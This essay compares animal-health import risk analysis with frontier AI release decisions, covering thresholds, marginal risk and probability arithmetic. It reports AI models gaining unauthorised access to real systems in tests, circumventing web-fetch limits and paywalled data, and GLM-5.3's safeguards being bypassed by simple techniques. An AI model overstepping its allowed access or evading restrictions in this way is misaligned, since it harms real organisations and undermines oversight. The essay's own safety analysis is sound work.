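# Animal-health import risk analysis and what it offers the quantitative assessment of frontier AI risk

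## How countries assess imported animals, and how AI developers assess models

Governments use import risk analysis to decide whether, and on what conditions, to admit live animals, meat, semen and other animal products that could carry disease. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), an intergovernmental body known as the OIE until 2022, sets out the method in its Terrestrial Animal Health Code, the reference text for trade in land animals. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, face a similar decision whenever they finish a model. They can release it, release it with restrictions, or hold it back. In both cases, data are scarce because the event that worries people most is rare or has never happened. Veterinary services have worked on this problem for longer, and under legal pressure to show their reasoning, so AI developers and regulators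 may be able to use parts of their method.

### One shipment of beef

Foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious viral infection of cattle, pigs and sheep, reached Germany, Slovakia and Hungary in 2025. All three have since eradicated it and regained official disease-free status, as WOAH (2026) recorded at its General Session in May. When a disease-free country gets a request to admit chilled beef from a country with an outbreak, the traditional response is a ban. In *International trade and the spread of animal diseases*, Murray (2006), an analyst at the Canadian Food Inspection Agency, describes countries that in effect blacklist any exporter reporting the disease, even where international standards exist that would control the danger. Past epidemics give these countries reason for caution. Murray links the British epidemic of 1966–67 to sheep meat from Argentina and, more tentatively,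 the one of 2001 to contaminated meat in waste food that farmers fed to pigs. But a ban also shuts exporters out of a market when the danger is small.

Officials who analyse the risk of an import instead of banning it work through the four components listed in the Code's chapter *Import risk analysis* (OIE, 2022): hazard identification, risk assessment, risk management and risk communication.

Import risk analysis begins with hazard identification. OIE's *Handbook on Import Risk Analysis for Animals and Animal Products* (2010) defines a hazard as an agent in an animal or product, or a condition of either, that could harm health. Murray explains that a pathogen counts as a hazard only if the imported species can carry it and it may be present in the exporting country. If the importing country also has the pathogen, that country must already be controlling it or require vets to report it. The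 foot-and-mouth virus clearly meets these criteria. The classification is yes or no, and the analysis can stop if nothing qualifies.

The next step is risk assessment, where risk combines how likely the harm is with how large it would be. Analysts estimate both by following a pathway, the chain of events that must all happen for the hazard to cause harm. In the beef example, an infected animal has to get past inspection at slaughter, the virus has to survive chilling and transport, scraps of the meat have to reach pigs, and the pigs have to catch the disease and pass it on.

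The Code divides this work into four steps. In the entry assessment, analysts estimate the chance that the beef brings live virus into the country. In the exposure assessment, they estimate the chance that susceptible animals or people then meet it, for instance pigs through kitchen waste. The consequence assessment covers what would follow from that contact and how probable each outcome is, from sick herds to the cost of control, compensation and lost export markets. Risk estimation combines the three results into an overall measure. (Older texts, Murray's among them, call the first step "release assessment", a name that invites confusion once AI developers, who release models, come into the discussion.)

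The Code lets analysts give their estimates in words or in numbers, and they usually use words for routine decisions. They may also stop early. If the entry assessment shows no significant risk, they don't need to estimate exposure, and if exposure is negligible, they don't need to estimate the cost of an epidemic. Murray points out that the assessment should exclude revenue that a domestic industry loses to foreign competition, because disease doesn't cause that loss.

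In risk management, officials decide what to do. They compare the estimated risk with the level their country accepts, which trade lawyers call its appropriate level of protection, and if the risk is too high they look for measures to reduce it. For beef, a common measure is to admit only matured and deboned meat, because the acid that forms in muscle after slaughter inactivates the virus, but virus in marrow and lymph nodes can survive. Officials then repeat the assessment with the measure included to see whether the remaining risk is low enough. They must also keep the harm to trade small, so a stricter measure than the risk requires is a fault in the analysis.

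Risk communication should continue throughout the analysis, from the very start. Officials consult the exporting country, livestock producers and consumer groups, disclose their assumptions and uncertainties, and submit the analysis to peer review. OIE's reason for this openness is that when data are incomplete, readers of a poorly documented analysis cannot tell the facts from the analyst's value judgements. The same reason applies well beyond livestock.

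### From the back of an envelope to trade law

Veterinarians assessed import risks long before anyone wrote the procedure down, and Murray describes many of those early efforts as "seat of the pants" work without proper documentation. The structure for analyzing these risks came from engineering, where Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who worked on nuclear plant safety, defined risk in 1981 as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer to the first question is a scenario, and a full statement of a risk gives the likelihood and consequence of every scenario. Randall Morley, of Canada's agriculture department, brought this style of analysis to animal imports with a model that the OIE's scientific review published in 1993. Murray's description of risk analysis closely follows Kaplan's questions and adds a fourth, about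 what people can do to reduce the likelihood or the damage.

Import risk analysis gained legal weight with the World Trade Organization's 1994 Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement), which requires countries to base import health measures on a risk assessment. According to the OIE handbook, a country can either adopt the measures in the international standards or choose a higher level of protection and justify it by scientific risk analysis. WOAH's *User's guide* presents the Code's method as the way to justify that choice. Murray notes that when the evidence is too thin to complete an assessment, a country may impose a provisional measure but must then seek the missing information within a reasonable time.

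By the end of the decade the practice had become a discipline, and Beckett (2000), in *The Development and Validation of a Computerised Expert System*, gathered 55 import risk analyses for review. The OIE adopted the Code's chapter in 1998 and last updated it in 2018. That version still appears to be current, because WOAH's *Proposed amendments to the Terrestrial Animal Health Code* (2026), the package for the May 2026 session, contain nothing on the chapter, and its *Work Programme for the Terrestrial Animal Health Standards Commission* (2026) lists no revision of it.

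### How developers decide whether to release a model

AI developers recently wrote their own rules. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, that version defined capability levels and the mitigations that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each one. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the mitigations in place before a model reached the next level.

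Other developers built similar frameworks. Staff run evaluations, which test whether a model can do things such as find flaws in software or help with the steps towards a biological weapon. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has committed to adding safeguards. These may include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of how people use the model, and tighter security against theft. The developer then publishes a report on what it tested and found.

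OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded after further tests that Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems, without a person directing each step.

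OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the company decides whether to deploy such a model. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome. Everyone involved works for the developer or sits on its board, whereas the seller in the beef case has no vote on whether the beef is imported.

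The frameworks also change quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal test, and began preparing a new version of its framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release. The version history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), together with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), shows nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, a period in which WOAH's chapter did not change.

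GovAI counts the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices align with SB 53 and with the code of practice under the AI Act.

### What a capability threshold leaves out

Compared with the beef assessment, a capability threshold looks most like hazard identification. The finding that Astra can break into well-defended systems resembles the finding that the exporting country has foot-and-mouth disease, but it is more detailed because the tests also show how potent the hazard is. The tests do not show how many people would try to use the model for attacks, how often the safeguards would stop them, how much the attackers could have done without the model, or how much damage would result. A veterinary analyst would address those questions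 under exposure and consequence.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) treat risk as veterinarians do, as a combination of likelihood and severity, but they find that leading developers rely on capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They call the modelling of how AI leads to harm "nascent" compared with practice in older safety-critical industries, and they found little research that refers to explicit risk estimates. Some developers, such as Meta, use a threshold as the point at which to withhold a model or stop its development, while Anthropic and OpenAI use it as the point at which to add safeguards. Developers often leave no safety margin for abilities that the tests missed or that improve after the assessment.

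Thresholds are defensible because developers can test a capability before release, whereas nobody can observe the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened. While models were weak, thresholds also served the same purpose as early stopping in the Code. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model with its standard protections if the model's capabilities were far enough from the thresholds. This was a fair shortcut, because a model that cannot help with an attack adds no risk to the pathway.

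The shortcut stops working once models approach a capability threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Astra is past OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold. Once a model has crossed a threshold, someone has to estimate how much risk remains with the safeguards on, and measuring its capabilities more exactly will not provide that estimate.

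Developers have begun to fill the gap. When Anthropic rewrote its policy later that February, it introduced Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", and the European code of practice calls for risk estimates, which a developer may express as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. The frameworks therefore do more than test capability. But Ziosi and colleagues find no specific guidance on how to present such estimates so that they stay useful for a decision without hiding the uncertainty. Import risk analysts have had to take positions on this since the 1990s.

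### What would count as transfer

Others have already suggested that AI developers borrow from older fields. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI risk practice has developed "in a vacuum" and recommends techniques from finance, cybersecurity, enterprise risk management and environmental assessment. Ziosi and colleagues cite frameworks that draw on nuclear power and aviation, and comparisons with healthcare. Neither list includes animal health. No published study seems to fully compare animal-health import risk analysis with AI risk assessment, so anyone making the comparison has to combine separate veterinary and AI sources.

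The commentary in AI Frontiers names four traits that set AI risk apart: it changes fast, it usually involves an adversary, it is broad, and it harms society as well as the firm. Animal health is only a partial match. The harm does extend beyond the firm, since a meat importer takes the profit while other people's herds get infected. But a virus does not deliberately look for ways round inspection, as some users of an AI model will with the controls on it. Animal health does not look promising on pace either, since the chapter has stood since 2018, and by the commentary's reasoning slowness alone is enough to pass over a field.

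Import risk analysis should probably be judged part by part, because each part has its own assumptions and one can fail for AI while another holds. A part transfers if its assumptions hold for AI or if someone can repair them. Exposure assessment, for example, relies on past experience of how often a control fails. That experience becomes outdated when users adapt to an AI safeguard, but testers who deliberately attack the safeguard can supply a new failure rate, which would be an imperfect repair. Other assumptions may have no substitute. An estimate of what an outbreak would cost usually assumes that the authorities can end it, as Germany, Slovakia and Hungary did in 2025. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it up, so a cost estimate that depends on recall is no longer valid after that.

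## What counts as a hazard, and where the border lies

Every import risk analysis starts with a long list of pathogens, which the analyst shortens using the yes/no sort. For the chilled beef, African horse sickness virus comes off the list at once because nobody expects to find it in beef. It does matter for horses, and the OIE's handbook works through the case of horses bound for New Zealand. If an agent does infect cattle, the analyst has to decide whether the exporting country has it, which is harder. A lack of reported cases does not settle that, since a country that never tests for a disease has none to report, so the analyst also has to judge the exporter's veterinary services and surveillance.

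A disease also doesn't count as a hazard if the importing country already has it and neither controls it nor requires vets to report it. If the country does either, the disease agent remains a hazard, but import restrictions may not be stricter than the country's domestic restrictions for the same disease.

Even when a hazard remains, the analyst may not have to assess it. If the Code already recommends measures for the disease, the importing country can adopt those instead of doing a risk assessment, according to OIE. This saves a lot of work, because others have already agreed on what makes the product acceptable.

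AI developers have no such shortcut, since "safeguards" is not yet a specification the way "matured and deboned" is. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI, GLM's developer, so the comparison needs an outside check. But with a gap that wide, a standard for AI would have to specify a test result, not just a type of safeguard.

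The sorting works for animals because veterinarians can name the agents, the importing country is either free of the disease or trying to control it, and goods must cross a border where an official can stop them.

### Lists of diseases and lists of AI risks

The European code of practice contains the nearest thing to an official list of AI hazards. Every developer that signs it must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks that their own model might pose.

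The MIT AI Risk Repository has a much longer list, with 1,725 risks taken from 74 earlier frameworks and grouped into 24 categories. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate those categories. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only the categories they knew about, so each category had between 34 and 163 raters. For each category, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, looking five years ahead. The top level, catastrophic, meant for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming that companies and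 governments add no new precautions, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within the five years if no new precautions were taken. They rated dangerous capabilities highest, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With precautions, their estimates for these two risks fell to 12%, but no risk fell below 5%.

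These percentages may well be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that their panel consists of specialists without a record of accurate prediction, that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do, and that people who are worried about AI may be more likely to volunteer. But even if the panel's estimates were ten times too high, every category would still have about a 0.5% or greater chance of catastrophe, and nobody would drop a hazard from the list at those odds. Veterinary analysts find the yes/no sort useful because it removes so many candidates, but it would remove none of these 24 categories.

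One reason is that beef can carry only the diseases of cattle, while a general-purpose model can in principle contribute to almost anything on the list. The entries also differ in kind from pathogens. "Competitive dynamics", one of the five risks the panel rated most severe, is a condition of the industry and not a property of any model, so nobody can test a model for it as a laboratory tests a carcass for foot-and-mouth virus. Other entries overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under dangerous capabilities as well as under weapons and cyberattacks, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, so adding up the entries would count it twice.

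An analyst could avoid this problem by dividing the categories until each entry is something a tester can check for in a single model, such as the ability to turn a newly discovered software flaw into a working attack. Capability thresholds do roughly this, and at that level the veterinary method of sorting hazards works again, because a weak model fails the test and is excluded. But a list of testable abilities will always omit some harms that the broad categories would cover, even though those categories are too vague to test for.

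A hazard can also be listed and still go unassessed. Harm to AI systems themselves was one of the 24 risks, but the severity scale's ten areas of harm did not include it. Several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question, and Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts.

Veterinary lists have gaps too. British scientists identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (mad cow disease) in 1986, after cattle had been eating contaminated feed for years, and no earlier import analysis could have included it. Vets guard against unlisted diseases through surveillance, reporting sick animals even when they cannot name the cause.

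AI developers can do something similar by searching the records of what their models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which a model had reached the internet and done damage there. A first filter flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic searched this many because a smaller search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set that turned out to contain another break-in. Even the larger search began with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it would have missed a new kind of misbehaviour that involved no network. Surveillance helps with unlisted hazards, but somebody still has to decide what counts as an unusual case.

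### When the hazard is already present

An importing country has the most to protect when it is free of a disease. If it already has the disease and does nothing to control it, one more infected animal changes little, and a ban mainly shelters local farmers from competition. This is why, under the SPS Agreement, a country should not hold imports to a stricter standard than domestic products that carry a comparable risk.

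In AI, the same argument is made in terms of marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to existing risk. If people can get dangerous help from a model they have already downloaded, withholding another with equal ability and safeguards protects hardly anyone. The argument is sound, but whether it applies to a given model depends on how far the freely available models lag behind it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until somebody publishes better weights, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Epoch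 AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months early in the year and likened the difference in ability to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag in cybersecurity seems to be longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that some of these scores come from only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tested the previous GLM model and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. These estimates are so rough that it is hard to say whether the gap is still closing.

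Developers can also choose which abilities to release. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot AI measured its model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights, so Kimi's general score may overstate how useful the model is to an attacker. Import analysts ask whether each disease is present, and anyone who argues from marginal risk should likewise assess one ability at a time. None of these estimates deals separately with biological weapons, for example, so they don't justify calling that hazard "already present".

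On Epoch AI's numbers, the veterinary rule would exempt a closed model that scores 160 or less in cybersecurity, provided its safeguards are at least as strong as GLM-5.3's. It would not exempt Astra or Opus 5.5. The rule therefore exempts models about half a year behind the frontier, and the hard decisions about other models still have to be made.

The lag still helps in estimating how much those decisions matter. Suppose releasing a frontier model would add an illustrative two percentage points to the yearly chance of a major cyberattack, and an equally dangerous open-weight model will appear in six months whatever the developer does. The release then adds about one percentage point in total, because the danger would exist anyway after six months. As a rule of thumb, marginal risk is the added yearly risk multiplied by the lag in years, so a shorter lag weakens the case for withholding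 a model.

However, a delay can also reduce the eventual danger. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to trusted defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which gave them a head start on attackers who now have GLM-5.3.

A more serious weakness of the argument is that the baseline moves. Suppose ten developers in turn publish the weights of models that each add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a major attack. Each can truthfully call its contribution small, though together they have added five points. A country with foot-and-mouth disease can lower its baseline again by eradicating the virus, but published weights stay in circulation. Each developer therefore compares its model with a baseline that earlier releases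 have permanently raised.

The veterinary rule also contains a condition that the plain argument from marginal risk lacks. An importing country can disregard a disease it already has only if it is not trying to control that disease. A country that is fighting an outbreak may hold exporters to requirements as strict as those for its own farmers. For AI, this would mean asking what a government does about the dangerous models already in circulation.

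In the United States, the answer so far appears to be very little. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the framework does not yet cover open models. The developer of a closed model no more capable than GLM-5.3, an open model, could therefore complain of unequal treatment. But the import rule requires equal treatment without setting how strict it must be, so the government could comply by reviewing open models too.

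### Exposure before release

Officials can rely on a border because infected meat abroad cannot reach pigs at home until somebody ships it. Model release, the obvious counterpart for AI, is a less reliable border because models affected outside systems several times in 2026 while only their developers or testers were using them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White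 House. It judged the real-world impact minimal, but outsiders cannot easily check that judgement because the company withheld the organisations' names, partly at the organisations' request.

More serious cases had come to light in the summer. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-deployment cybersecurity tests. By September Anthropic had counted four such incidents, all in tests from the same outside partner. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

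AISI's tests of Mythos 5 went wrong in a different way. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had enabled internet access on purpose, as it did for all its cyber tests at the time, so the access was not a misconfiguration.

Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, but that rate comes from a hacking exercise with internet access and the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Testers switch off these safeguards to measure what the model can do. Each use of a model before release can therefore be more dangerous than a use after release, although there are far fewer uses before release. The Code also accounts for volume, since risk increases with the amount of a commodity that a country imports.

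Despite these incidents, an analyst can keep the idea of a border by applying it to any step that widens what a model can reach or who can use it. A developer might connect the model to the internet for a test, then open it to staff, to selected partners and to paying customers, and perhaps eventually publish the weights. The Code's wording allows this, because its entry assessment concerns the introduction of an agent into "a particular environment", under stated conditions of amount and timing, and that environment could be a company's own network. A developer could make a short entry assessment at each step and stop early where the risk is negligible, as veterinary analysts do. OpenAI's separate protections for research, internal use and public release are already a partial version of this approach. Under such a rule, AISI's decision to enable internet access would have counted as a crossing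 and required an assessment beforehand.

The wider definition would have helped less in the other cases. The people who ran the misconfigured tests did not know they were opening a border, so they would have had no reason to assess the crossing. In some of the October cases, Claude found a way around the limits on its access, so no person decided on a crossing.

Veterinary authorities handle laboratory escapes under separate rules. In 2007, for example, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright research site in southern England and infected cattle on nearby farms. Anyone adapting import risk analysis to AI would have to add similar rules and treat containment failure as a pathway with its own probability.

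*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This is the equivalent of an import ban, but it will make it harder for testers to learn how a model behaves on real websites, and they may not learn some of this until customers are using the model.

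## Entry and exposure: calculating the chance along a pathway

After settling on a hazard and a border, an analyst has to estimate how likely the hazard is to cross that border and reach an animal that can catch it. The OIE's handbook has a separate volume, published in 2004, on making this estimate quantitatively. The arithmetic is simple, but most of the work goes into finding the inputs, and checking the answer against real events is harder still.

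### From a tree to a probability

Analysts often begin by drawing a scenario tree, a diagram of the pathway that branches wherever events could go more than one way. For example, a carcass from an infected animal may pass or fail inspection, and meat that passes may or may not still carry live virus on arrival. The analyst assigns a probability to each branch and multiplies the probabilities along the path that leads to harm.

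Each of these is a conditional probability, the chance that a step happens given that all the earlier steps have happened. The analyst therefore needs to know how often the virus survives in infected carcasses that pass inspection. Inspectors are more likely to notice an animal with blisters than one that caught the virus the day before, so these carcasses are not typical of all infected carcasses, and a laboratory result from visibly sick cattle may not apply to them.

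The following figures for the chilled beef are invented. One carcass in 10,000 comes from an infected animal, half of those pass inspection, and a tenth of those that pass still carry live virus when they arrive. The probability of entry is then 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 in a million per carcass. Scraps from one contaminated carcass in 1,000 reach pigs, and one such contact in ten infects a pig. Multiplying the probability of entry by 0.001 × 0.1 gives a chance of 5 in 10 billion that any given carcass leads to an infected pig.

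A country imports many carcasses, so the analyst needs the chance that at least one of them is harmful. If p is the chance that a single carcass is harmful, the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100,000 carcasses, this formula gives a 39% chance that live virus enters the country, but only about a 1 in 20,000 chance that a pig catches it. An official who saw only the entry assessment would probably refuse beef that they might well accept after seeing the exposure assessment too.

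The gap between entry and infection is much smaller for live animals than for products. *Acceptable risk in animal biosecurity import risk analysis*, Pharo's account of New Zealand's experience, treats exposure assessment for live animals as fairly straightforward because imported animals nearly always meet other animals. For products, the analyst also has to consider how much virus is enough to infect an animal. Laboratories often express this as the dose that infects half the animals that receive it, but even that figure is poorly researched for most viruses. According to Pharo, a model that uses it also implies that a single virus particle has some small chance of starting an infection. Under such a model, no contaminated shipment has a risk of exactly zero, so somebody has to decide which risks are small enough to ignore.

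### A thousand cattle

Testing adds one more branch to the tree. A test's sensitivity is the share of infected animals it detects, so an infected animal tests negative with probability one minus the sensitivity.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country imports 1,000 cattle. The prevalence of the disease, meaning the share of animals that have it, is 0.1% in the population they come from. Vets test every animal and remove those that test positive. The test has a sensitivity of 95%, so it misses 5% of infected animals. The chance p that a given animal is infected and the test misses it is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005. The chance that at least one infected animal gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.00005)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The expected number of missed animals is 1,000 × 0.00005 = 0.05, or one for every twenty shipments on average.

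As long as the risk is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of shipments. Ten such shipments have a 39% chance of letting in at least one infected animal. Beyond that, the risk grows more slowly because a probability cannot exceed 1. The chance is 99.3% for a hundred shipments and practically 100% for a thousand, although a thousand would bring in ten times as many infected cattle as a hundred.

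The formula also assumes that the animals are independent, meaning that one animal's infection doesn't change the chance that another is infected. That is reasonable if the 1,000 cattle come from hundreds of farms, but not if they all come from one, because animals that live together infect each other.

Now suppose all 1,000 cattle are in a single herd. The herd has a 1% chance of being infected, and if it is, 10% of its animals have the disease. The average prevalence is still 0.1%, and the expected number of missed animals is still 0.05. But 99 times out of 100, the herd has no infected animals to miss. An infected herd has about 100 infected animals, and a test that misses 5% of them will almost certainly miss at least one. The chance of any miss therefore falls to about 1%, but when it happens, about five infected animals get through together.

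The test results may depend on each other too. Suppose the test fails because 5% of the batches of test fluid are faulty, and a faulty batch misses every infected animal. The test's average sensitivity is still 95%, but the chance of a miss drops to 0.05%, and a miss now lets in about 100 infected cattle.

| Shipment of 1,000 cattle (invented figures) | Chance that any infected animal gets through | Average number when it happens | Average over all shipments |
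|---|---|---|---|
| Many herds | 4.9% | 1 | 0.05 |
| One herd | 1% | 5 | 0.05 |
| One herd, test fails by the batch | 0.05% | 100 | 0.05 |

An analyst who knows only the average prevalence and the average sensitivity would report a 4.9% chance of a miss for all three shipments. For the last two, that overstates the chance of a miss and understates how many infected animals are missed when one occurs. Whether the error matters depends on the disease. If one missed animal is certain to start an epidemic, the shipment from many herds is about five times as likely to start one as the shipment from a single herd. If each missed animal has only a 1% chance of infecting local cattle, the two shipments are almost equally risky, each with about a 0.05% chance of doing so.

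Clustering also makes a record of clean shipments less informative. If each shipment comes from a single herd, there is a 60% chance that fifty shipments contain no infection, so an official who relaxed the rules after fifty clean shipments would have learned very little about the next one.

But it can also make controls more effective. An infected herd produces about 95 positive tests, so a vet who refuses the whole shipment when many animals test positive will almost never let the infection through. The vet can't refuse a shipment over a single positive, because some healthy cattle test positive too. If 1% of them do, a clean herd of 1,000 will produce about ten positives, but a limit of thirty would separate clean herds from infected ones quite reliably. Counting positives doesn't help if a faulty batch of tests misses every infected animal, and it wouldn't help with an AI safeguard that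 a single trick defeats everywhere.

Published assessments vary in how they treat clustering. In *Risk of Introduction of Bovine Tuberculosis (TB) Into TB-Free Herds*, Avila, Gonçalves and Perez (2018) studied cattle movements into southern Bahia, Brazil. They multiplied the chance that the farm of origin was infected, the share of infected animals on such a farm and the chance that the test missed an infected animal, then applied the formula to the number of animals a farm bought. This treats each animal as if it came from a different farm. The error is probably small for legal purchases, because farms made at most two a year, and there is no error when a farm buys only one animal.

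Bulk products are harder to assess because they have no natural unit. Pharo notes that for animal feed the choice of n is somewhat arbitrary and that contamination is probably clustered within the shipment. Counting each kilogram of pork as independent raises the same problem, since ten kilograms may come from ten pigs or from one.

### When the inputs are uncertain

The cattle example used one exact number for each input, but analysts rarely know the inputs exactly. They may know only that a test detects between 87% and 100% of infected animals, and most likely about 95%. A Monte Carlo simulation carries this uncertainty through to the result. The analyst replaces each uncertain number with a probability distribution, often a Pert distribution, which is a smooth hump defined by a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. A computer draws one value at random from each distribution, calculates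 the risk and records it, then repeats this thousands of times. The analyst can then report the middle result and a range. Models that use random draws are called stochastic.

Foddai, Kelly and colleagues (2020) ran such a model 20,000 times in *Quantitative assessment of the probability of introducing bovine brucellosis into English cattle*. Brucellosis is a bacterial disease that makes cows abort and can also infect people. England has been officially free of it since 1985, but imported cattle brought it back in 1993 and 2003.

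Their model accounts for clustering on two levels. For each consignment, it first assumes the herd of origin is infected and calculates the chance that at least one infected animal gets through. It then multiplies this by the chance that the herd is infected, and applies the 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ formula again across all consignments that reach English herds. The single-herd shipment of 1,000 cattle is the simplest case, with only one consignment.

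English vets were supposed to test only cattle more than a year old from countries without official disease-free status, and in 2016 only 0.5% of imported cattle came from such countries. The result therefore depended mostly on how much infection the officially free countries had missed. In the main version of the model, Foddai and colleagues allowed for up to 0.2% of herds in those countries to be infected, the limit in European law. The officially reported rate was far lower, with one infected herd found among almost 1.4 million in 2013.

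For 2016, the model gave a 2.8% chance of at least one introduction per quarter, or about one every nine years. The 90% range ran from one every two years to one every seventy years.

Foddai and colleagues then did a sensitivity analysis to see how strongly each input affected the result. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the simulation runs by one input and by the result, then compares the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The share of infected herds in officially free countries had a correlation of up to 0.90. The next highest was 0.27, for the share of infected animals within an infected herd. They had taken that share from a single Turkish study because they lacked data from England's main trading partners.

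When the analysts dropped the 0.2% limit and relied on reported cases, the estimate fell to about one introduction in 125 years, although no import figure had changed. The new estimate is well outside the 90% range of the first one because that range reflects only the uncertainty they wrote into the inputs. More random draws would have made the first estimate more stable but no more accurate.

Similarly, a sensitivity analysis ranks only the inputs in the model, so it cannot reveal an import route that the analyst left out or an assumption that has no input of its own, such as independence. It is therefore useful that OIE lists both a sensitivity analysis and an analysis of the dependence between inputs among the outputs of a quantitative assessment.

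Dependence between inputs can change the result considerably. A country with weak veterinary services may have both more infection and worse testing. Suppose prevalence and the share of infected animals that testing misses each have an equal chance of being at a low value or at ten times that value. If the simulation draws the two independently, the risk averages about 30 times its lowest possible value. If they are always both low or both high, it averages about 50 times that value, so ignoring the link would underestimate the average risk by about 40%.

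### What published assessments cover

*Quantitative risk assessment for infectious disease introduction in animal populations* (2025) is the most recent survey of this work. The reviewers searched two scientific databases for studies from 2010 onwards, found 1,933 records, and ended up with 34 studies, including four found through earlier reviews. They excluded studies for their scope rather than their quality, leaving out those on human health, those that assessed risk in words or scores, and those that did not estimate the chance of a disease entering a country or region free of it. Even so, the 34 studies amount to only two or three published assessments a year worldwide, covering 16 pathogens in total. Veterinary agencies may have done others that never reached a journal.

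The methods are mostly up to date by the Code's standards. Of the 34 studies, 33 were stochastic and 33 included a sensitivity analysis. Most used @Risk, a commercial Excel add-in for Monte Carlo simulation. Thirteen referred directly to scenario trees or similar diagrams.

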